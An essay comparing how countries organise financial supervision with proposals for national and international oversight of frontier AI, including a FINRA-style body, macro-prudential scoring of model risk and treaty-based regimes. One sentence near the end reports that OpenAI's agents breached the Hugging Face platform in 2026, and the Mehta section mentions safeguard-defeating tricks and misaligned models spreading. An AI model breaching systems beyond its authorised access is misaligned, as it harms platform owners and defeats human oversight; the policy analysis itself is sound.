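Financial supervisors check that banks, insurers and investment firms can pay what they owe and treat customers honestly. Governments have merged and split these supervisors for decades, so researchers can compare dozens of countries that organised the same job differently. The job resembles overseeing AI developers in some respects. The firms know more about their own risks than any official does, many sell across borders, and their failures can hurt people who were never their customers.

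### One supervisor, several, or two with different aims

In a sectoral system, banks, insurers and securities firms each have their own supervisor. In an integrated system, a single agency supervises all of them. A "twin peaks" system divides supervision by aim, with one agency responsible for the soundness of every kind of financial firm and another for conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers. Those aims can conflict. A bank profits when it sells its borrowers worthless insurance, so an official concerned mainly with the bank's survival may be slow to object.

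*Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2006) reviews the arguments for and against merging sectoral supervisors. Many financial groups own a bank, an insurer and a broker, and a sectoral supervisor sees only part of the group. The group can also sell a product through whichever division has the lightest rules, which is regulatory arbitrage without moving abroad. But a merged agency may have vague goals and grow too large to manage, and the merger itself is disruptive. Australia merged its supervisors in 1998 without phasing in the change. Experienced staff left, and their replacements had to supervise kinds of firm they did not yet understand.

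By the end of 2004 there were 29 fully integrated supervisory agencies worldwide, about half of them in Europe. The financial crisis of 2007–08 did not produce agreement on the best model. Calvo, Crisanto and colleagues surveyed 82 jurisdictions for a 2018 study, summarised on VoxEU, and found that about 15% had changed their model since the crisis, mostly towards integration. The sectoral system was still the most common.

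### Grades for supervisors

Čihák and Podpiera, both then at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested whether integrated supervisors do better work. They measured quality by the grades that assessors, mostly from the IMF and the World Bank, had given countries for complying with international standards. Their banking data covered 65 countries, and most of the assessments dated from 2000 to 2002. Each country received 1 to 4 points on each of 30 items, for a total between 30 and 120.

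Twelve of the 65 countries had a fully integrated supervisor, and they scored about 14 points higher than the rest. Adjusting for the general quality of each country's regulation reduced the gap to 8 points, and adjusting for income per head reduced it to under 5. The margin of error on that last estimate is wide enough that the true difference could be zero. Rich countries tend both to supervise banks well and to have integrated supervisors.

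In a smaller sample of 36 countries with grades for banking, insurance and securities, the researchers compared four aspects of supervision in each sector, controlling for income. Integrated supervisors scored higher in all twelve comparisons, but only four of the differences were statistically significant even at the 10 percent level, and none of those were in banking. The largest differences, in insurance and securities, were about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The quality of supervision was also more even across sectors where one agency supervised them all.

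Merging financial supervisors did not noticeably save staff. In 14 countries that merged their supervisors between 1998 and 2002, staff numbers grew by 16% from 1996 to 2003, compared with an average of 23% across all 61 countries with data. Growth varied so much between countries that this difference means little.

These results give mild support to merging supervisors. They cannot show whether one supervisor is better than two with different aims, because Čihák and Podpiera counted twin peaks systems as integrated. A good grade also does not guarantee that banks survive. Norway created its integrated supervisor in 1986 and entered a systemic banking crisis in 1987.

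### Capital, bad loans and crises

Barth, Dopico and colleagues (2002), in *Bank Safety and Soundness and the Structure of Bank Supervision*, examined the banks themselves, using 1999 data from 70 countries and excluding offshore centres. Their seven outcome measures are modelled on the ratings that American supervisors give banks, and include capital, bad loans, costs, profits and exposure to sudden withdrawals. They controlled for national income and growth, corruption, the origin of the legal system, the supervisors' powers and independence, limits on banks' other business, and foreign ownership.

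Among the 58 countries that had not been centrally planned economies, banks held less capital where there were several supervisors. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The gap was 2.4 percentage points of assets, about a third of the average level. Banks in countries with several supervisors were also more exposed to withdrawals. Barth and colleagues consider this consistent with "competition in laxity", in which supervisors relax their demands to attract banks. They found no clear link between the number of supervisors and either bad loans or profits.

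The capital and withdrawal results lose statistical significance when the sample includes the 12 formerly planned economies. Even in the main group, only eight of the 58 countries had more than one bank supervisor, so the estimate depends heavily on a few very different countries, including Argentina, Rwanda, Turkey and the United States.

The two studies also define "one supervisor" differently. Barth and colleagues counted the authorities that supervise banks, while Čihák and Podpiera asked whether one agency supervises banks, insurers and securities firms. India, Italy and Spain had a single bank supervisor but separate agencies for the other sectors. Australia and South Korea had an integrated agency, yet Barth and colleagues recorded several bank supervisors in each. The same country can therefore be classified as having one supervisor in one study and several in the other.

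The IMF economists Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, used the crisis that began in 2007 to test earlier reforms of financial supervision. Since the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, many governments had changed the structure of supervision, often by consolidating it, and had reformed its governance, such as supervisors' independence and accountability. Both kinds of reform were associated with lower economic resilience. This casts some doubt on Čihák and Podpiera's measure, which gives higher grades for the same qualities of governance. Quintyn and colleagues considered whether two institutions, one watching individual firms and the other the whole financial system, would check each other better.

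*The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019), a review published by the European Central Bank (ECB), examines whether the central bank should supervise banks as well as set interest rates. A central bank also acts as lender of last resort, lending to sound banks that run short of cash. If it supervises banks, it already knows which ones are sound. Critics fear that a central bank with both jobs would keep interest rates too low, or go easy on a weak bank, to protect its own reputation.

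In data covering up to 97 countries, the researchers found no evidence that growth was lower, or inflation further from its target, where the central bank supervised. They also looked at credit booms, periods when lending grows unusually fast, and counted how often a banking crisis occurred in the same year or the next two:

| Credit boom in the previous two years? | Separate supervisor | Central bank supervises |
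|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23% (26 of 112 country-years) | 14% (24 of 173) |
| No | 20% (62 of 305) | 14% (73 of 520) |

Ampudia and colleagues emphasise the first row, and suggest that central banks may handle booms better because they more often limit the size of mortgages during them. But the second row shows that countries with a separate supervisor had more crises even without a boom, so about two-thirds of the gap may be unrelated to booms. The comparison has no controls, and it can count one crisis up to three times. For example, a crisis in 2008 counts for 2006, 2007 and 2008. By contrast, Barth and colleagues had found that bad loans were about 4 percentage points higher where the central bank supervised. The ECB is both a central bank and a supervisor, so it has an interest in the answer.

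### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure grades, capital and resilience, which need not move together. Reverse causation also plays a part, since governments often reorganise supervision because it has failed. In the survey by Calvo and colleagues, nearly a third of the 19 jurisdictions hit by the crisis changed their model afterwards, compared with 15% of the whole sample. A researcher who compared structures a few years later could easily blame the new structure for the crisis that prompted it. Barth and colleagues tested for this kind of feedback, found it only for bad loans and used a method that corrects for it. Čihák and Podpiera say they cannot tell whether merging improves supervision or good supervisors are more likely to merge.

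There have also been few independent crises to study. The 2007–08 crisis struck many countries at once through connected markets, so it was closer to a single event than to dozens of separate tests. Rich countries with large financial sectors may have been both the most eager to reform and the most exposed to the crisis, in which case the result Quintyn and colleagues found would be weak evidence about the reforms' effects.

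The quality of supervision also varies within a single structure. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered American banks, closed local offices, nearby banks took more risk, although the same agency still supervised them under the same law, only from farther away. Ampudia and colleagues describe this finding by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, and also cite evidence that a minimum number of on-site inspections reduces risk. A cross-country study that records only how many agencies exist would miss both effects.

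The statistics therefore don't support strong claims about whether one authority or several should govern AI. They don't show that a single authority prevents disasters, and the evidence that several authorities weaken standards comes from only eight countries. Researchers can't settle the question by making the same comparison for frontier AI, because most countries have no frontier developer to supervise.

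### Britain's single supervisor

Between 1997 and 2001 Britain replaced ten supervisory agencies with one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Bank of England gave up bank supervision but remained the lender of last resort. In the FSA's early years no bank suffered a run, but the insurer Equitable Life closed to new customers in 2000 after promising some policyholders more than it could afford. Ministers praised the FSA's light-touch supervision.

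Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, depended on borrowing from other financial institutions. The markets for such loans froze in August 2007, and in September the bank's depositors queued to withdraw their savings. Ampudia and colleagues trace the failure to the bank's risky funding and inadequate oversight by the FSA. The FSA's own auditors concluded in 2008 that its officials had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough on how the bank would cope if markets changed. People also blamed the Bank of England for not providing emergency loans sooner.

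The merger of ten agencies into one had joined the supervision of banks to that of insurers and brokers, which interact with banks to some degree. It had also separated the people who knew a bank's condition from the people who could lend to it, and those two jobs depend heavily on each other in a crisis. In Simon's terms, the government had drawn a boundary through one of the strongest links in the system.

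In 2013 the government abolished the FSA and adopted a form of twin peaks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The separate Financial Conduct Authority regulates conduct and also supervises the soundness of smaller firms. The change put bank supervision and emergency lending back in one institution. On VoxEU, Ampudia and colleagues cite Britain as a prominent example of a country that returned supervision to its central bank.

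Britain changed its rules and its style of supervision when it split its single supervisor, so its later record cannot isolate the effect of the split or establish that the single supervisor caused the failure. Popper warned reformers that making many changes at once makes it hard to tell which change had which effect. The United States went into the same crisis with many supervisors, and hundreds of its banks failed.

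### Banks that choose their supervisor

American banks have long been able to choose their main supervisor by choosing their charter. A national charter puts a bank under the OCC, while a state charter puts it under a state supervisor and one of two federal agencies. Until 2011, a savings charter put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

These supervisors differ in strictness. For many state-chartered banks, state and federal supervisors take turns rating the same bank, on a schedule unrelated to its condition. Any consistent difference in the ratings must therefore come from the supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues, whose study the ECB review describes, found that federal supervisors were twice as likely as state ones to downgrade a bank. Kisin and Manela found a reason for leniency at the OCC and the OTS, which both relied on fees from the banks they supervised. Banks that paid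 higher fees faced softer supervision and took more risk. A strict supervisor might lose that income, because the bank could shrink or change its charter.

Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007 by changing its charter. It nearly collapsed within months, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the OTS. The case shows how easily a very large firm could change supervisors, though it does not prove that Countrywide moved to escape scrutiny or that a stricter supervisor would have saved it.

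The American evidence covers two different arrangements that both count as "several authorities". When state and federal supervisors take turns, a bank that satisfies a lenient one still has to face the other. This is close to the capture model, in which adding a second regulator makes it harder to keep regulators silent. When a bank chooses its supervisor, it needs to satisfy only one, and each supervisor has a reason to please it.

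Europe removed much of this choice for its largest banks in 2014, when the ECB took over their supervision from national authorities. A large bank can avoid ECB supervision only by moving its headquarters out of the euro area. Banks expected the ECB to be tougher. Before it took over, the banks due to move to ECB supervision lent less and raised their capital ratios, compared with smaller banks that stayed with national supervisors. National officials still do much of the inspecting in joint teams, because they know the local language, law and firms.

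Economists have found two weaknesses in this division of labour. In a model by Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, national inspectors expect the central supervisor to use their findings against national interests, so they inspect less thoroughly. The final decisions can then be more lenient than if the national supervisors had made them alone. In a model by Colliard, a tougher central supervisor gives banks a stronger reason to hide information. An international AI authority that relied on national offices for its test results would face both problems.

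### A FINRA for AI

In 2026 several people proposed copying a different part of American finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the country's brokers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that this arrangement, called a self-regulatory organisation, works because membership is compulsory, the industry funds it, and a public agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can veto or change the rules. FINRA's rules have the force of law, and a broker can appeal against a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

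*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create such a body for AI. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which the body would oversee. The body would test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and any organisation whose model scored high enough on certain benchmarks would count as a frontier lab. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger grew serious enough.

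Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Days later, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also favoured outside testing and one American-led system over a patchwork. Firms may prefer one regulator because it costs less to deal with, but the capture model implies that it also costs less to influence.

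On 29 September the White House signed a weaker, voluntary accord with six technology companies, which promised internal controls, outside auditors and a review by independent directors. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the companies had until the end of the month to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed the FINRA model among the ideas that people had suggested.

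The comparison with finance is strongest on expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which a private body could pay but Congress does not allow for civil servants. Thomas also favors a private body for its independence, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Independent members of the body's board would outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the private body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor could impose one.

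Thomas also wants each new independent member to be approved by separate majorities of the industry members and the independent members. This would keep out people whom developers do not respect, but it would also let developers block any critic they feared, and over time the independent seats could fill with people acceptable to the firms. FINRA's public majority protects against capture only if the industry cannot choose who is in it.

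The small number of frontier developers is a problem here, as it is for Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokers, but if six AI companies funded a regulator equally, each would supply a sixth of its income. Thomas proposes charging computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would dilute any one developer's influence, although Google is both a developer and a large provider.

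Developers must also be unable to avoid the body. Thomas would make membership compulsory for any organisation with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations. The government supervisor would make any later changes to the threshold, since members would want to set it to their own advantage. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Makers of open-weight models have little reason to comply, so the duty would fall on the American firms that deploy those models. Thomas accepts that determined individuals would still get hold of forbidden models. Anyone with a computer can run a model with public weights, whereas a foreign broker needs access to American markets to serve American customers.

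Critics of the plan disagree about what should replace it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on finance to argue that self-regulators can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection, because AI depends on markets that Congress never regulated. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas tries to address both worries by placing a public supervisor above a private body. The same developers would therefore answer to two authorities with overlapping powers to make and enforce rules, and could not choose between them.

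### Early warnings and safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from another part of finance, the Basel III standards that bank supervisors agreed on after the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was safe on its own. But several banks can each look safe while holding the same assets, so that one fall in prices hurts them all. Mehta argues that AI governance has the same gap, because developers and governments test models one at a time. The proposal covers the models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated.

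Its first layer is a warning system. Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government coordinator in a common format. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each to specialists who had agreed in advance how to respond, for example by cutting a system off from the network. Because it receives everyone's reports, the coordinator could notice failures with a common cause among developers that share data, cloud providers or software. For example, it might find that the same trick defeats the safeguards of two firms' models in the same month, which neither firm could see alone.

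The second layer sets safety requirements in the way that Basel III sets bank capital, with riskier activity requiring a larger buffer. One of its three measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model m could do:

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

C is the computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous or most widely used system. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. A capable model in a sealed laboratory would score almost zero because R is tiny, so Mehta sets a minimum for R in case someone connects the model later.

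Another measure counts hours of testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, full access counts as 1 and being able only to send questions and read answers counts as 0.2. If a firm's own staff count as 0.3 for independence, a thousand hours of their testing with full access counts as 300, while a thousand hours by fully independent testers who can only ask questions counts as 200. With full access, the outsiders' hours would count as 1,000, so a firm can raise its total by giving them more access.

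The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Models with high potential for damage, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would face slower deployment, more audits or tighter isolation. Requirements would also rise when capabilities across the industry grew unusually fast, as banks' capital buffers do during credit booms.

Developers would have a strong incentive to game these scores. Banks that calculate their own risk similarly tend to choose favourable assumptions, so the current Basel rules set a floor at 72.5% of the figure that a standard method gives. A bank that calculates its risk as 50 must use 72.5 if the standard method gives 100. Mehta would also use a standard method as a check, by making developers publish their own estimate next to a standardised one and letting outside auditors check both.

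But a standard method is harder to apply to AI models than to banks. An accountant can check a bank's capital because assets must equal liabilities plus capital, but no such identity exists for a model's autonomy or reach. Lenders also charge a shaky bank more, which warns supervisors of trouble, and there is no comparable market signal of the risk that a laboratory will lose control of its model. AI capabilities can also change within weeks, whereas credit cycles last for years. Mehta acknowledges that the scores could therefore look rigorous and give false assurance, and proposes to test the scheme in exercises before relying on it.

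Mehta suggests that a central coordinator could collect reports from several of Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators. That would keep many inspectors while giving one office a view of the whole industry. However, the model by Carletti and colleagues suggests that inspectors will report less if they dislike how the centre uses their findings. Mehta also worries that a government could use the coordinator to spy on developers or punish those out of favour, and would limit by law how the reports may be used.

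The most serious difference from banking is the lack of a last-resort remedy. When a bank's buffers fail, the central bank can still stop a run by lending, but no authority has an equivalent remedy if a misaligned AI system spreads. Warnings must therefore lead to action sooner than they do in finance. In Mehta's American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would receive the reports, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the models. Neither agency can currently enforce a response or compel developers to report incidents. Unless Congress gave one of them those powers, the scheme would repeat the British mistake of separating the officials who know about a danger from those who can stop it.

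## Lessons from the history of international treaties

A national coordinator like the one Mehta proposes could demand reports only from developers under its government's jurisdiction. Covering the others requires governments to agree with each other, and they have tried many kinds of agreement on trade, weapons and pollution. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) searched that history for lessons on whether one international body should govern AI.

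They define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. The World Trade Organization (WTO) handles most international trade policy, for example, while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment. They ask about the number of authorities, but the important factor in several of their cases is how much the subjects of different treaties depend on one another.

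### Arguments for one body

A central body can have great political power. A WTO member must normally offer every other member the terms it gives its most favoured trading partner, and this principle became a foundation of world trade. The WTO also influences environmental treaties, whose negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The UN Environment Programme has no comparable authority to settle overlaps between environmental treaties, and disputes over responsibility and contradictory policies have followed.

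The WTO may owe that strength to American support. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the United States backed the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank, so these institutions may only have given American power a legal form. Recent history fits that reading. American governments blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which from December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. An AI agency that relied on one powerful sponsor could lose its authority in the same way.

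One body is also cheaper to run and to attend than several. Each environmental treaty has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them all. AI governance is starting to split up in the same way. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes three UN gatherings on AI and digital policy that overlapped in Geneva in one week of July 2026. Holding them together saved on travel, but a delegation of two could not attend all three at once. Separate agencies must also compete for the same scarce machine-learning specialists.

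### Arguments against one body

Central institutions take a long time to set up. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and it took another eight to enter into force. Trade talks slowed as more countries joined. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

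Neither example cleanly shows how much delay centralising causes. Kyoto could take effect only when the industrialised countries that had ratified it accounted for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, so after the United States refused to ratify, the treaty had to wait for Russia. The Uruguay Round took eleven times as long as the 1947 talks, but it had 45 times as many pairs of countries to reconcile (7,750 against 171) and also created the WTO. Even the 1947 pace would be slow for AI, where the best open-weight model recently trailed the frontier by about three months.

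A central body may be brittle. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s, and companies had undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Lobbyists can focus their efforts on a single body, but a system of many forums favours whoever can afford to send people to all of them. Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised system collapses only if all its parts fail at once. But AI bodies that rely on the same developers' test results could all fail together. A central body can reduce its brittleness through periodic renegotiation or sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless members renew it.

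The researchers also describe a trade-off between how many countries join a treaty and how much its rules demand. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the American Senate to reject a strict treaty, so they let each country set its own pledge and submit it for review, with few legal obligations. This was meant to let the president join without the Senate. The United States later withdrew, but the weaker terms remained for everyone else.

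Which countries join an AI treaty matters more than how many do. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A treaty between those two countries alone would cover about 90% of that computing power, while one joined by every other country would cover about 10%. The two-country treaty would still do little about models whose weights were already public.

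### Moving between forums

When several institutions cover one subject, governments can pick the one that suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to deal with intellectual property, but richer countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

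Weaker parties can also switch forums. Campaigners against landmines left the slow UN weapons talks for a new forum, which produced the Ottawa Treaty. They got a stricter treaty sooner, but with fewer countries in it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined. By 2019, activists frustrated with the talks on autonomous weapons were threatening to do the same.

Gaps between treaties can cause unintended harm. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a replacement. These gases spare the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, which climate negotiators were trying to reduce. The parties did not correct this until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, and they gave themselves a long period to carry it out.

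Supporters of centralisation can argue that a single environmental body would have noticed the conflict sooner. Opponents can reply that the parties to the Montreal Protocol fixed it by amending their own treaty, without a higher authority. In Simon's terms, the negotiators had separated two strongly linked problems, ozone and climate. The number of institutions did not cause that error, since a single climate body that left out ozone would have made it too.

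### What chosen cases can prove

Cihon and colleagues chose cases to illustrate considerations they had already identified. Such cases can show that something is possible, for example that a treaty can promote a harmful substitute, but not how often it happens. Suppose history contained 20 centralised and 20 fragmented systems, and half of each kind succeeded. Structure would then make no difference, yet one scholar could write a paper citing only the ten centralised successes and ten fragmented failures, and another could cite only the rest.

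The cases also influenced one another. Kyoto's targets and timetables followed the Montreal Protocol, whose approach came from an earlier treaty on air pollution. The WTO grew out of the 1947 tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral deals. This history is therefore evidence that central bodies are powerful, that they are slow to build, and that scattered institutions can unite by themselves, though this took decades.

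A fairer test would list every treaty on a subject, classify each treaty's structure before looking at its outcome, and then compare the two groups. Even then, success might cause centralisation instead of following from it, because governments probably build strong central bodies where they already agree. The studies of financial supervisors had the same problem.

The three researchers recommend that governments judge a central body by its design, because locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They also recommend that governments monitor whether the scattered bodies are organising themselves in the meantime. They do not claim to have found a general rule. A longer version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same trade-offs to machines that could outperform human workers at every task, and keeps both recommendations.

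### An atomic agency for AI

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of OpenAI, proposed a central body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would oversee any company or government whose AI exceeded a set level of capability. Like the IAEA, it would carry out inspections. It could also order audits, enforce safety standards and restrict the deployment of dangerous systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea.

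The International Atomic Energy Agency has 178 members. Its inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material into weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons accept these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they promise not to acquire such weapons and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick think the nuclear non-proliferation regime is a poor model for AI because a nuclear weapon needs scarce material and a large programme that even governments struggle to hide, while most of what goes into AI spreads easily and private firms lead the work. The nuclear regime also held because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of weapons, which left other countries with no alternative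 supplier. Today a country that rejected American conditions on AI could turn to Chinese models.

Inspectors might be able to count advanced chips as they count uranium, because companies in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and make over 90% of them. But the same chips can train an AI medical scribe or a tool for cyberattacks, so inspectors would also have to learn what a data centre was computing. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights can run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than it took to train.

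The atomic agency is one of many proposed models. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, from scientific panels to emergency responders. It also warns that people who borrow designs from decades ago may underestimate how much governments now prefer to adapt existing institutions and sign non-binding agreements.

### A regime complex

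Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. These institutions would assess the science, set standards, spread the benefits of AI and protect collective security. Membership could differ for each job. Nearly every country might help assess the science, while a smaller group with similar aims might agree on strict standards. Work could also start before any country had ratified a treaty.

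The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering, is an example of a small group with wide influence. It rates countries on whether they follow sound practices, and banks reduce their dealings with those on its blacklist. The IMF and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. A similar rating of countries' AI rules would make it more costly for a developer to move to a lax jurisdiction. However, rival powers could set up their own ratings.

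They also see drawbacks in a regime complex. With nobody in charge, institutions can leave gaps or repeat each other's work, and dissatisfied governments can create competing bodies. To limit this, they want countries to agree on shared principles from the start. Whether that is enough depends on how easily the four jobs can be separated. Institutions can assess the science without settled standards. Spreading benefits and protecting security are harder to separate, because wider access to capable models also gives more people the chance to misuse them.

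### Shared modules and mutual recognition

Riley and Bommelaer de Leusse (2025), in *A Call for Modular Multistakeholder AI Governance*, propose that countries keep their own laws but share some of the work of applying them through two kinds of module. One would set common methods for assessing AI systems, much as the IFRS Foundation sets accounting standards that many countries use. The other would be a global body of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups that would check systems against ethical and safety standards before they reach the market. National regulators could rely on its findings but would keep the power to enforce their own laws.

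If six developers each needed an audit in 30 countries, that would take 180 audits. One shared audit per developer would reduce the total to six. But if an auditor missed 20% of faults, all 30 countries would miss the same ones. Two shared audits per developer would miss only 4% if their errors were independent, and would bring the total to 12. Riley and Bommelaer de Leusse do not explain who would pay for the modules, or who would be responsible if a system passed and then caused harm.

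Mutual recognition requires fewer new institutions because each country agrees to accept tests from laboratories that another country has approved. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that a meeting of officials and experts found that it requires shared definitions, shared benchmarks and agreed procedures for checking compliance. One participant said that technical systems must exchange information, while laws need only be able to coexist.

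Countries can therefore accept the same test result while setting different limits. Suppose an approved laboratory finds that an AI scribe gets the drug name wrong in 2% of notes. A country with a limit of 3% would allow the scribe and one with a limit of 1% would not, and neither would have to repeat the test. Singapore has begun to build what such a system needs by matching companies with outside testers and accrediting the testers. Each country must remain free to reject a careless laboratory, as with Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators.

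### International bodies at the end of 2026

Governments have built something close to a regime complex:

| Body | Who takes part | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from every UN region | Assess the evidence on AI | Makes no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 national delegations in July 2026 | Discuss policy | Has a mandate for only one more session |
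| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024 | Share methods of testing models | Cannot make a developer give access |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not yet in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Cooperate on AI development | No Western members |
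| Pax Silica, led by the United States | 24 signatories | Secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals | Non-binding |

The convention is the only one of these that would bind its members to rules on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to take effect. At least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

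The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives reasons why governments delay ratifying the convention after signing it. A government gets credit for signing and has to do little in return, while ratifying may require a vote in parliament and new laws. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its members would also monitor compliance and interpret the text, which could gradually narrow each government's choices. The EU could move first because its AI Act already covered much of what the convention requires.

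The Council of Europe's AI convention illustrates the trade-off between breadth and depth. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all signed it, but it lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. The EU will apply the convention's principles to them through the AI Act, Norway will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity to limit the convention's effect. Since private companies build nearly all frontier models, the only binding treaty on AI could be in force and have little effect on the companies that build them.

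### Conflict, coordination and catalyst

Cihon and colleagues proposed three measures for monitoring a system of separate bodies. Conflict is how far the bodies' rules and principles oppose each other, coordination is what the bodies do to support each other, and catalyst is whether they organise themselves to fill gaps. They suggested measuring these with surveys of practitioners, maps of which bodies cite each other, and software that detects contradictions between documents.

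The stated principles conflict little, since the G7, UNESCO and the Chinese government all call for AI that is safe, fair and transparent. The sharper division is in membership. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation would split AI governance into two camps. A conflict like the one over hydrofluorocarbons could also develop if one body promoted open-weight models to help poorer countries while another tried to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

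The UN bodies coordinate best. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the panel must present its findings at each Dialogue, which keeps the science separate from the politics. However, the panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue will meet only once more, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, unless governments extend it.

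The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain, also cover many of the same risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the report. Two reports can reach more governments than one, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them.

On the third measure, the record is mixed. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on that summer's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each full assessment. The day the brief came out, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification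 and convene governments when AI crossed certain levels of capability.

Existing international bodies can help governments identify dangers, but none can inspect a developer or halt a model. The largest gap is the lack of power to halt a model. Even identifying dangers depends on national arrangements. The American government's testing centre, for example, had agreements with five developers by May 2026, but these give no other country a right to the results.

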